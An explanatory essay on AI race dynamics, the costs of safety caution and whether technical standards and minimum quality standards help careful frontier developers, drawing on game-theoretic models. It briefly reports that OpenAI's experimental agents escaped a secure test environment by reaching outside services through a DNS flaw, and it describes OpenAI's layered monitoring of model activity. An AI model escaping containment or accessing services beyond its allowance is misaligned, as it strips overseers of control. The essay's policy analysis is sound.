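# Can technical standards stop careful AI developers from losing to reckless ones?

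## What is a technical standard, and why might caution cost an AI developer?

A technical standard is a written, agreed specification for a product, test or process. For example, standards set the size of printer paper and how laboratories measure lead in paint. Companies follow most standards by choice, and a standard is binding only when a law, a contract or a gatekeeper requires it. A gatekeeper is a firm or institution whose approval others need in order to sell, such as an insurer or a large buyer. Standards bodies draft and publish the standards. The best-known international body is ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and in Europe CEN and CENELEC do much of this work.

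A handful of companies build the most capable general AI models. These frontier developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete for customers, researchers and computing power. Each also takes safety measures, such as testing a model before release, guarding it against theft, or delaying its release. The safety cost is what a developer gives up by taking these measures. A careful developer bears that cost and a reckless one avoids it, and since they compete for the same customers, the careful one may fall behind. "Careful" and "reckless" describe conduct here, since a company can be careful about one thing and reckless about another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan a standards body of their own, which raises the question of whether a common standard can remove the careful developer's disadvantage.

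### Standards, regulations and promises

A 1998 circular from the White House budget office defines standardisation broadly, as the "common and repeated use of rules, conditions, guidelines or characteristics" for products, production methods and management practices. Under that definition, a standard may set the meaning of a term, the dimensions of a part or the procedure for drawing a sample. Three AI governance researchers, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, quote the circular in their proposal for AI safety standards, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022.

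Regulations and voluntary commitments can cover the same behaviour as technical standards. A regulation is a rule that a public authority makes and backs with legal penalties. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes about its own conduct and can withdraw. For example, a legislature could require a developer to test a model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, or the company could promise on its website to do so. A standards body could specify how to run the test, including which tasks to use, how many attempts to allow and what score counts as a warning. Laws and promises tend to be too general to include these details.

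| | Technical standard | Regulation | Voluntary commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | A standards body, usually by consensus among companies and other experts | A legislature or public agency | The company |
| Who checks it? | The company, or an outside tester or certifier | A public authority, sometimes with outside assessors | The company, and any outsiders it lets in |
| What follows a breach? | Loss of a certificate or a customer; a legal penalty only if a law or contract demands the standard | Fines, orders or a ban on sale | Criticism and loss of trust |
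| How fast does it change? | Slowly, but often faster than regulation | Usually slowest | As fast as the company likes |

O'Keefe and colleagues call standard-setting slow and bureaucratic, but they argue that standards bodies can still revise a standard sooner than a government can amend a rule, because standards bodies have less legal procedure to follow.

One document often mixes all three instruments. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* itself, and the framework applies to models as defined in two laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Union's AI Act. In it, OpenAI writes that emerging risk management standards, including ISO 42001, inform its approach. This is a weaker connection to a standard than certification, in which an outside body states in writing that a company meets the standard.

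### Kinds of standard

A quality standard sets how good or safe a product must be. For example, a child's car seat has to hold in a crash. A compatibility standard lets products from different makers work together, as HTTP lets any browser fetch a page from any website. A measurement standard defines how to measure something, so that a litre of petrol is the same amount at every pump.

O'Keefe and colleagues note that perhaps most standards aim at compatibility or at making information easier to find. Safety is a narrower purpose, and harder to achieve with a voluntary standard. A printer maker that ignored the common paper sizes would hurt its sales, but an AI developer that skips a safety test may notice no loss and can sell its model sooner.

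Standards also differ in what they cover. A performance standard sets a result that a product must achieve in a defined test. For example, when a laboratory drops a bicycle helmet onto an anvil, the shock inside must stay below a limit. A management-system standard specifies how an organisation runs its processes. A restaurant kitchen that follows one keeps a written hygiene plan, names someone responsible and records its fridge temperatures, but these steps don't guarantee that any particular meal is safe.

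ISO 42001 is a management-system standard for AI. A developer could follow every process in it and still release a dangerous model. Performance tests are not enough either, because a model may pass them all and be dangerous in some way that nobody thought to test. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want several layers of requirements. Besides meeting requirements for the system itself, the organisation would have to make extensive good-faith efforts to find and fix problems, and it could not conclude from a completed checklist that the system is safe.

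### What caution costs

The four main parts of the safety cost are delay, computing power, staff and refused business. Figures for some of them appeared in the second half of 2026.

Delay is the most visible way caution can set a developer back. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast body of data. Amodei wanted the time to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security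 incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if needed.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, the delay uses up about half of a large lead over a US rival, and between a ninth and a quarter of a large lead over China. The true loss is probably smaller, because the company's other research continues and rivals may slow down too. It is also hard to tell from outside whether this was a real pause. As one commenter on the post suggested, a company that has just finished pretraining one generation of models might spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway.

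Anthropic also added a different, shorter wait. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research into more capable ones. Amodei describes this as an experiment.

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and a score rewards success. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI gave as its two main reasons a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might cross the company's threshold for critical cyberattack ability.

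The second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, within the period that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reviews, and covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that agents had again escaped a secure test environment, despite upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), experimental models had reached outside services through a flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses.

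I would not add the two companies' lost weeks together to estimate how much caution slows a developer down. Anthropic chose to wait, while OpenAI stopped after its containment had failed. A company in that position has to make repairs for its own protection, whatever its rivals are doing, so some of OpenAI's lost time was due to the failure rather than to caution.

Computing power is easier to count. OpenAI's newer monitoring system begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a fragment of text. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run models on monitored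 work. The percentage varies widely between workloads and does not apply to computing that OpenAI leaves unmonitored.

When a developer assigns staff to safety, it gives up the other work they could have done. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects. They come from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams, which advance the company's models. Their salaries stay the same, but Anthropic loses the progress they would otherwise have made.

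Refused business is the hardest cost of caution to measure, because nobody sees the sales that did not happen. Lotz lists paused model launches among Anthropic's voluntary measures. Amodei goes further, writing that the company has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees only in part, writing that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing at a near-term cost.

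Caution can also help a developer recruit. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think it will help them fit in. Even if the candidates are sincere, the mechanism rewards only the kinds of caution they have heard of.

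### Why a promise made alone is fragile

A company can try to bind itself in advance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One element they share is a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes a similar practice, in which a developer sets risk thresholds beforehand, commits to safeguards at each, and is ready to pause if they are not in place. But METR also finds that companies intend to update their policies from time to time, so a company can still change its commitment to halt.

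In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the organisers of a public statement against the company cited that decision in November.

RogerDearnaley, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, describes Anthropic as asking for every frontier developer, itself included, to be slowed down, but refusing to stop unilaterally unless disaster looks inevitable. The commenter defends this position with their own illustrative odds, in which things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance if another company in the race does. If Anthropic stopped and the others carried on, a good outcome would become less likely, so stopping alone makes sense only if it changes what the others do.

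The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on an 80% figure that each developer supplies about itself. Several rivals can each believe they have the better odds, in which case none of them stops.

Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic did delay a model, so a company can be cautious without having promised to be. But rivals and customers could plan around the promise while it was in place, whereas they learn of a discretionary delay only when the company chooses to announce it.

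OpenAI has come to a similar view of acting alone. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. According to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI reasoned that its own pause had hurt it competitively and that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. Common rules would give each developer a clearer idea of what its rivals had to do. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or what evidence would be enough to meet it.

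### The 2022 proposal and the reply

O'Keefe and colleagues had made a broader case for standards four years earlier. They expected technical standards to form the basis of much AI regulation, and described how this tends to happen in the United States. Safety experts in industry informally agree on good practices. A private standards body turns some of these into a standard, lawmakers refer to that standard in a law, and international bodies then try to harmonise it across countries. O'Keefe and colleagues did not claim that this was the best way to regulate a technology. The drawbacks they listed included the heavy presence of industry employees in standards bodies and the price of the documents, often hundreds of dollars each.

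Part of the case for standards holds even without any law. When each company has its own loose version of a safety practice, a newcomer has to work it out from scratch. A standard gives the newcomer a precise version to follow and lets specialists take their skills from one employer to the next. Both effects lower the cost of safety. A standard also gives outsiders a minimum to judge developers against.

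Peter Cihon, whose 2019 report had already called for work on AI standards, supported the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues. But he warned that standards mostly spread good practice from the leading companies to everyone else, and that it is hard to influence the leaders with them. In frontier AI, the leaders' conduct matters most. Cihon thought this problem was serious but not insurmountable.

Another, more hostile reader argued that safety may require measures beyond any standard, in which case compliance is a distraction. Worse, the reader said, a standard could slow the most responsible developers and let one that doesn't care about standards win the race, adding to the penalty for caution that supporters of standards hope to remove.

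A defender of standards who works in the area pointed to the web, where common protocols have coordinated a whole industry. The sceptic replied that those protocols had led to countless security flaws, which engineers patched later. They are also compatibility standards, which a company has its own reasons to follow. The defender argued more convincingly that leading companies are unlikely to defect, because they have large resources and face close public scrutiny, and so will want to be seen taking part. That is plausible for a company that depends on public trust, but much less so for one that doesn't.

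## When does the race punish the careful developer?

Leading companies may want to join a standard, but whether they follow it depends on what they could gain by breaking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that caution can put a firm at a disadvantage. Two simple games show when a shared standard could prevent this.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose that two AI developers each choose to be careful or fast without knowing the other's choice. If both are careful, each earns 10. If both are fast, each earns 7, because they take more risk and neither gets ahead. A careful firm facing a fast one earns only 4, because it loses customers and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates. These numbers are invented, and the outcome depends on a fourth, which is what a fast firm earns when its rival is careful.

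| This firm's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 4 |
| Fast, in a prisoner's dilemma | 14 | 7 |
| Fast, in an assurance game | 9 | 7 |

If a firm earns 14 when it alone goes fast, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better by going fast whatever its rival does, since it earns 14 instead of 10 against a careful rival and 7 instead of 4 against a fast one. Both firms therefore go fast and earn 7 each, although they would earn 10 each if both were careful.

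If the lone fast firm earns 9, the game is an assurance game. Now the best reply to a careful rival is to be careful, and the best reply to a fast rival is to be fast. A firm has to judge the probability, q, that its rival will be careful. Caution pays when

10q + 4(1 − q) ≥ 9q + 7(1 − q),

which simplifies to q ≥ 0.75. A firm that is 70% sure of its rival will still race, even though both firms would do best if both were careful.

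In an assurance game, a credible shared standard can be enough to keep both firms careful. It defines what counts as careful, and if it makes each firm more than 75% confident that the other will be careful, both will follow it out of self-interest. That confidence doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm gains by going fast whatever its rival does. The gain is 3 when the rival is sure to be fast and 4 when the rival is sure to be careful, so trusting the rival makes cheating slightly more tempting.

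Researchers disagree about which game AI developers are playing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If competitors hold back, a firm that accelerates may capture the whole market, and if they accelerate, a firm that holds back becomes obsolete. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. They say the assumptions that might lead the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous, because it raises the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, lets readers enter their own probability of catastrophe. This probability matters because a lead is worth less to a lone racer if racing puts the racer itself in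 more danger.

Public statements by company leaders don't show which game the companies are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A firm in either game could give these answers, because in both games it prefers a payoff of 10 to a payoff of 7. A more revealing question would be whether a company would stay careful once its rivals had slowed down and could not speed up again.

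### When cheating stops paying

In a prisoner's dilemma, a standard has to change what the firms earn. Suppose that both developers have adopted a standard and one considers cutting corners in secret. Let G be the gain from doing so, p the chance of detection, L the loss if caught, and B the benefit of certified status. An honest firm earns 10 + B, while a cheat can expect 14 − pL. Honesty pays when 10 + B is at least 14 − pL, or in general when

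pL + B ≥ G.

This is the compliance condition. In the example, G is 4, the difference between 14 and 10. If certification brings no benefit (B = 0) and a cheat loses 8 when caught (L = 8), the chance of detection must be at least 0.5. If certification is worth 2 (B = 2), a chance of 0.25 is enough. Customers, insurers and courts can all contribute to L or B.

B counts in full only if a firm that cuts corners can't hold the certificate. If the firm can keep the certificate until it is caught, it loses B only with probability p, and the condition becomes p(L + B) ≥ G. With the same numbers, the probability of detection must then be at least 0.4 instead of 0.25.

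Enforcement that is almost strong enough can be worse for the careful developer than no enforcement. Suppose B is 0, L is 8 and each firm has a 45% chance of being caught if it cheats, so a cheat expects to lose 3.6. A firm still earns more by cheating if its rival is careful (10.4 instead of 10), but it now earns more by being careful if its rival cheats (4 instead of 3.4). The stable result is that one firm cheats while the other stays careful and earns 4. Without the standard, both would have raced and earned 7.

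An assurance game needs much less enforcement. If a fast firm expects to lose just 1, caution is the better choice once a firm is 50% sure its rival will be cautious, rather than 75%.

These payoffs leave out the externality, the harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers. If two firms earn more when both race than when both are careful, neither game applies. The firms then have no reason of their own to want a standard, however much everyone else would gain from one.

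### More rivals and bigger prizes

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model that derives the temptation to cut corners from a few assumptions, rather than from invented payoffs. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI avoids disaster.

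A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and success is worth 1 to the winner. A loser gets 1 − e if the winner's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any capability, including its own. Suppose that a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ.
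- The risk of a disaster if it wins rises by ε. With n equal teams it wins with probability 1/n, so the team loses ε/n.

The two balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose full safety and the risk of disaster is 0. With three teams the risk is one third, and with five it is 60%. If enmity falls to e = 0.5, even four teams choose full safety.

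Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that danger increases with the number of competitors. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

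In this model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but the effect on risk depends on the same critical number. With few firms, more resources can make the outcome safer, because developers can put more into safety as well as speed.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that if one firm can credibly commit to caution, its rivals will slow down too. This could not happen in the prisoner's dilemma above, where each firm does best by going fast whatever its rival does. They also point out that a company may support common rules out of self-interest, because the rules ease the pressure to keep up with rivals.

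*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) expects less benefit from one company's restraint. Its model follows three developers from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research, while 5% always goes to safety. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all three have at stake. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

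| Case in Gan's model | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
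| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan calculates how much hazard an extra month of delay must remove before a developer will accept it. When all developers follow the same rule, the threshold is 0.25%, the monthly rate at which they discount later profits. A developer acting alone counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, so its threshold triples to 0.75%. The chance of beating two rivals to the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3%.

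Neither force alone produces such a fast race. The probability of catastrophe falls to 12% if the prize no longer depends on speed, and to 33% if it still does but each developer takes into account all the hazard it creates.

The ranking of the cases is more informative than the figures, which are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the importance of arriving early so that racing developers would choose the 50% share. The payoffs also leave out revenue from customers during the race.

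When Gan raises the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, racing developers respond by putting all of the remaining 75% into capability research. The probability of catastrophe still falls, but only to 53.6%. A standard that requires more safety work without limiting speed therefore loses part of its benefit. Gan applies this finding to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

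A voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would fail in this model, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. If one developer holds back, its rivals may slow down a little, keep their speed, or speed up. When the restraint is small, they slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each developer keeps regardless of who wins, where N is the number of developers. With three developers the threshold is 3, the ratio Gan assumes, so small restraint doesn't change the others' speed. Larger restraint makes them slow down part of the way.

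### When shared danger slows the race

Developers in Gan's model choose one level of research and keep to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, on a scale where a firm's top speed of AI development is 1. There is no danger while the leading firm stays within what safety research supports, but once it goes beyond that, a disaster may end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

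The result depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single hazard rate. They compare endless racing with "pacing", in which tied firms advance together, no faster than safety research does.

| Hazard rate | Which behaviour can sustain itself? | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
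| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not endless racing | Above 1 |

At low hazard, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they face no dilemma, and only outsiders would benefit from a slower race. At intermediate hazard, the firms are in an assurance game. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, the leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races, and 0.3396 if it slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing. Slowing down alone reduces its earnings by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to keep it racing. At high hazard, a leader gains from slowing down briefly even if its rival never does.

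Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller hazard is enough to make firms hold back. Shared technical work on safety could therefore help the careful developer even without a rule about speed.

These results assume that firms understand the hazard and lose everything in a disaster. If a firm underestimates the hazard, it will race as though the hazard were low.

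### Releasing a model too early

A developer also has to decide when to release its AI. *AI Safety and Competition*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), models two firms that each choose between releasing an AI now and testing it privately first. An unsafe AI can cause a catastrophe, and the firm pays for only part of the harm. Early release shows whether the AI is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. If only one firm releases in the first period, it also wins a larger share of the market in the second.

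If private tests are perfect, the firms learn nothing from releasing early. They would earn more in total by waiting, but each may still release early to get ahead of the other. Early release is more likely when the two AIs use similar technology. A head start is worth most when both AIs turn out to be safe, and similar technology makes it more likely that if one is safe, the other is too.

With poor tests, there may instead be too few early releases for the firms' joint profit, because each firm would like the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. But Choi and colleagues find that waiting is usually best for the public when a catastrophe would do great harm to society.

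Sometimes a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to fear of missing out. As in the assurance game, neither firm would gain by releasing early if the other waited, so an agreed testing period might be enough to make both wait. Better tests do not always reduce the pressure to release early. When a firm's private tests reveal more than a rival's release would, the rival's release makes the firm more eager to release early too.

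### Does it help to know what a rival can do?

A safety standard may require developers to disclose what their AI systems can do. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such disclosure can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 0 when neither team knows any capabilities, one third when each knows only its own, and five twelfths when each knows both. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead, so two teams that discover they are level take almost none.

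The result reverses when teams are less hostile and skimping on safety does more to help a team win. With µ and e both at 0.5, the risk is 67% with public information and 78% when each team knows only its own capability. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when teams don't know even their own capability, but a standard can hardly keep developers from knowing that.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption, so that a lead improves a competitor's odds without guaranteeing victory. Disclosing how close the competitors are then leads them to cut more corners if they are close and to compete less if they are far apart. Disclosure is more dangerous than keeping this information private only when small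 leads are nearly decisive. When luck matters more, disclosure often makes the outcome safer.

A large gap between competitors does not make all of them more cautious. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a capable competitor who has fallen somewhat behind a bitter rival may gamble on a risky technology to catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh view disclosure more favourably because they study what happens when firms hide their progress. They assume that a rival sees a new model only after a delay. During that time, a firm can speed up in secret and build a lead that its rival cannot erase. At intermediate hazard, firms can therefore sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. A longer delay turns the assurance game into something very like a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither firm will hold back although both would earn more if both did.

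The longest delay that pacing can survive depends heavily on the hazard. With the values in the table above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a limit of about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only about 0.09. Pacing survives any delay when the hazard is high, but no amount of openness sustains it when the hazard is low.

The models disagree partly because disclosure reveals different information in each. Teams in the older model choose their safety level once, so disclosure shows them how close the race is but gives them no chance to respond. Firms in the newer model use disclosure to see whether a rival has sped up, and the threat of a response deters both from doing so. A standard that made developers publish detailed capability scores could intensify a close race. It would be safer to have an outside evaluator confirm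 that each developer is keeping to agreed limits, including on unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies, such as METR's, could shorten the delay in this way.

Gan considers a more extreme form of openness, in which every developer publishes its capability findings at once. Nobody can then get ahead, and developers slow to the pace set by the common rule. But in practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors also see what they publish.

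Somewhat faster detection can even do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can never restart, and that each firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. But at intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection reduces what each firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first, which can eliminate an outcome in which both would have stopped at once. That outcome returns only when detection becomes faster still.

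## Does a minimum standard help the careful firm or its rival?

A careful firm's earnings relative to a reckless rival's depend partly on who benefits from its caution. Some safety measures benefit the buyer. A bank that uses an AI model to answer customers' questions will pay more for one that answers correctly and doesn't leak account details. Other measures mainly protect people other than the buyer, so the bank gains little if a developer spends months making its model refuse to help build a biological weapon.

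In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Most people facing that risk are neither investors nor customers.

A minimum quality standard sets a floor below which nobody may sell or certify a product. A floor can cost the careful firm money when buyers can see a kind of safety and already pay for it, but it usually helps that firm when buyers ignore that kind of safety. In an intermediate case, buyers want safety but can't tell which product has it.

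### When buyers cannot see quality

Akerlof (1970) explained this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* through the example of used cars, whose sellers know more about them than buyers do. In his numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should be sold.

At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5. That car is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better remaining cars then won't sell either. At any price p, the average car on offer is worth only 0.75p to a buyer, so nobody buys.

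Akerlof argued that dishonest trade tends to drive out honest trade, for the same reason that bad used cars drive out good ones. A careful AI developer is like the owner of a good used car. If customers can't check its safety work, they pay only for the safety they expect from an average model, and the developer doesn't recover the extra cost of that work.

A minimum standard can bring the market back. Suppose inspectors ban every car with a quality below 0.5. At a price of 1.5, the cars on offer range in quality from 0.5 to 1.5. Their average is 1, and a car of that quality is worth 1.5 to a buyer, so half of all cars can sell. But the owners of the best quarter still keep their cars, because buyers can't distinguish them from the rest. The best cars can sell only if the minimum rises to two thirds. A low safety standard could likewise help moderately careful developers without rewarding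 the most careful one.

Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, showed that quality can deteriorate in this way in many markets where sellers know more than buyers. Minimum standards increase welfare in some of them, although they are not generally the ideal remedy. Leland also found that an industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that the problem is general but found that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable, so hidden quality alone does not justify one.

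Disclosure may work better than a minimum standard. According to *Regulation of Charlatans in High Skill Professions* (2017), disclosure helps customers tell good practitioners from bad ones and so increases the supply of skill, while a new minimum standard reduces it. For AI, the equivalent would be publishing each developer's test results, not just whether it passed, although detailed capability scores could also intensify a race between closely matched developers.

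Sellers may prefer to reveal less. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) found that pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test. A higher pass mark could then make the market work better. But a firm far above the pass mark still gets the same certificate as one that barely reaches it.

Firms sometimes have reason to set and enforce a standard themselves. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, Gehrig and Jost (1995) found that this incentive weakens as monitoring becomes more expensive and as the number of member firms grows. Frontier AI has few developers, which makes self-regulation easier, but checking their work is expensive.

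Akerlof also noted that guarantees, licences and brand names help buyers judge quality. Disappointed customers can stop buying from a brand, so a developer has reason to protect its reputation for reliability. This works poorly for rare disasters, which customers may not observe until it is too late, and for harm to people other than the customer.

### A floor makes rivals more alike

Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, studied firms that compete on both quality and price when buyers can see quality. A firm with a better product can charge more partly because its rival's product is worse. A minimum standard forces the rival to improve, which makes the two products more alike, so the firms compete harder on price.

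A small example shows how much the better firm can lose. The leader's product has quality H, and its rival's has quality L. Buyers differ in how much they care about quality, which is measured by t and spread evenly from 0 to 1. A buyer's benefit from a product is t times its quality, minus its price. Each buyer chooses the product with the greater benefit, or neither if both would leave the buyer worse off. Production costs nothing.

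The buyer who is indifferent between the two products has a taste equal to the price difference divided by the quality difference. The buyer who is indifferent between the cheaper product and nothing has a taste equal to that product's price divided by L. Each firm chooses its best price given the other's, and the revenues are:

- leader: 4H²(H − L)/(4H − L)²
- rival: HL(H − L)/(4H − L)²

With H = 1, the results are as follows.

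| Rival's quality (L) | Leader's price | Rival's price | Leader's revenue | Rival's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.213 | 0.013 |
| 0.50 | 0.286 | 0.071 | 0.163 | 0.020 |
| 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.078 | 0.016 |

A minimum standard that lifts the rival from 0.25 to 0.5 costs the leader almost a quarter of its revenue, although the leader's own product hasn't changed. The leader's share of buyers rises slightly, from 53% to 57%, but each buyer pays much less. The rival earns about 50% more. Buyers gain the most in absolute terms, as the total value they get from the products, minus what they pay, rises by about 42%.

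The example leaves out the cost of quality. If quality were free, the rival would choose a quality of about 0.57 even without a floor, because that maximises its revenue. It chooses 0.25 only if better quality costs something. If the leader's quality stays the same, moving to 0.5 adds 0.007 to the rival's revenue, so the rival gains from the floor only if the improvement costs less than that.

The leader may also respond by raising its own quality. An increase from 1 to 1.1 would have added 0.026 to its revenue before the floor and adds 0.028 after it, so the leader has slightly more reason to improve. If it does, its revenue recovers to 0.191, before subtracting the cost of the improvement, and its rival's revenue rises to 0.022.

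In Ronnen's full model, where quality is costly, high-quality firms that already meet the standard respond by improving further to escape the fiercer price competition it causes. They only partly succeed, because the standard limits how different the products can be. Prices fall relative to quality, more people buy, and all consumers are better off. Ronnen considered the case for a standard even stronger when high-quality products also benefit people who don't buy them, as safety products do. The public can therefore gain from a standard that reduces the careful firm's advantage.

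These conclusions change if firms decide how much to produce and let the market set the price. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that a mild minimum standard always reduces total welfare in such a market. AI developers may partly compete this way, because they have to secure computing power before they can serve more customers.

Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, explain why. Firms that compete on quantity face less pressure on their prices, so they have less reason to make their products very different. A floor therefore corrects little but raises the cost of quality. In their model, the leader adds at most 0.055 units of quality for each unit that the floor adds to its rival's. Both firms lose profit, and a floor at about twice the quality the rival would choose for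 itself eliminates the rival's profit. Consumers gain overall, but less than the firms lose.

When firms compete on price, by contrast, a moderate minimum standard can help the low-quality firm by committing it to a better product. The high-quality firm then raises its own quality further, which relieves some of the competitive pressure on its rival.

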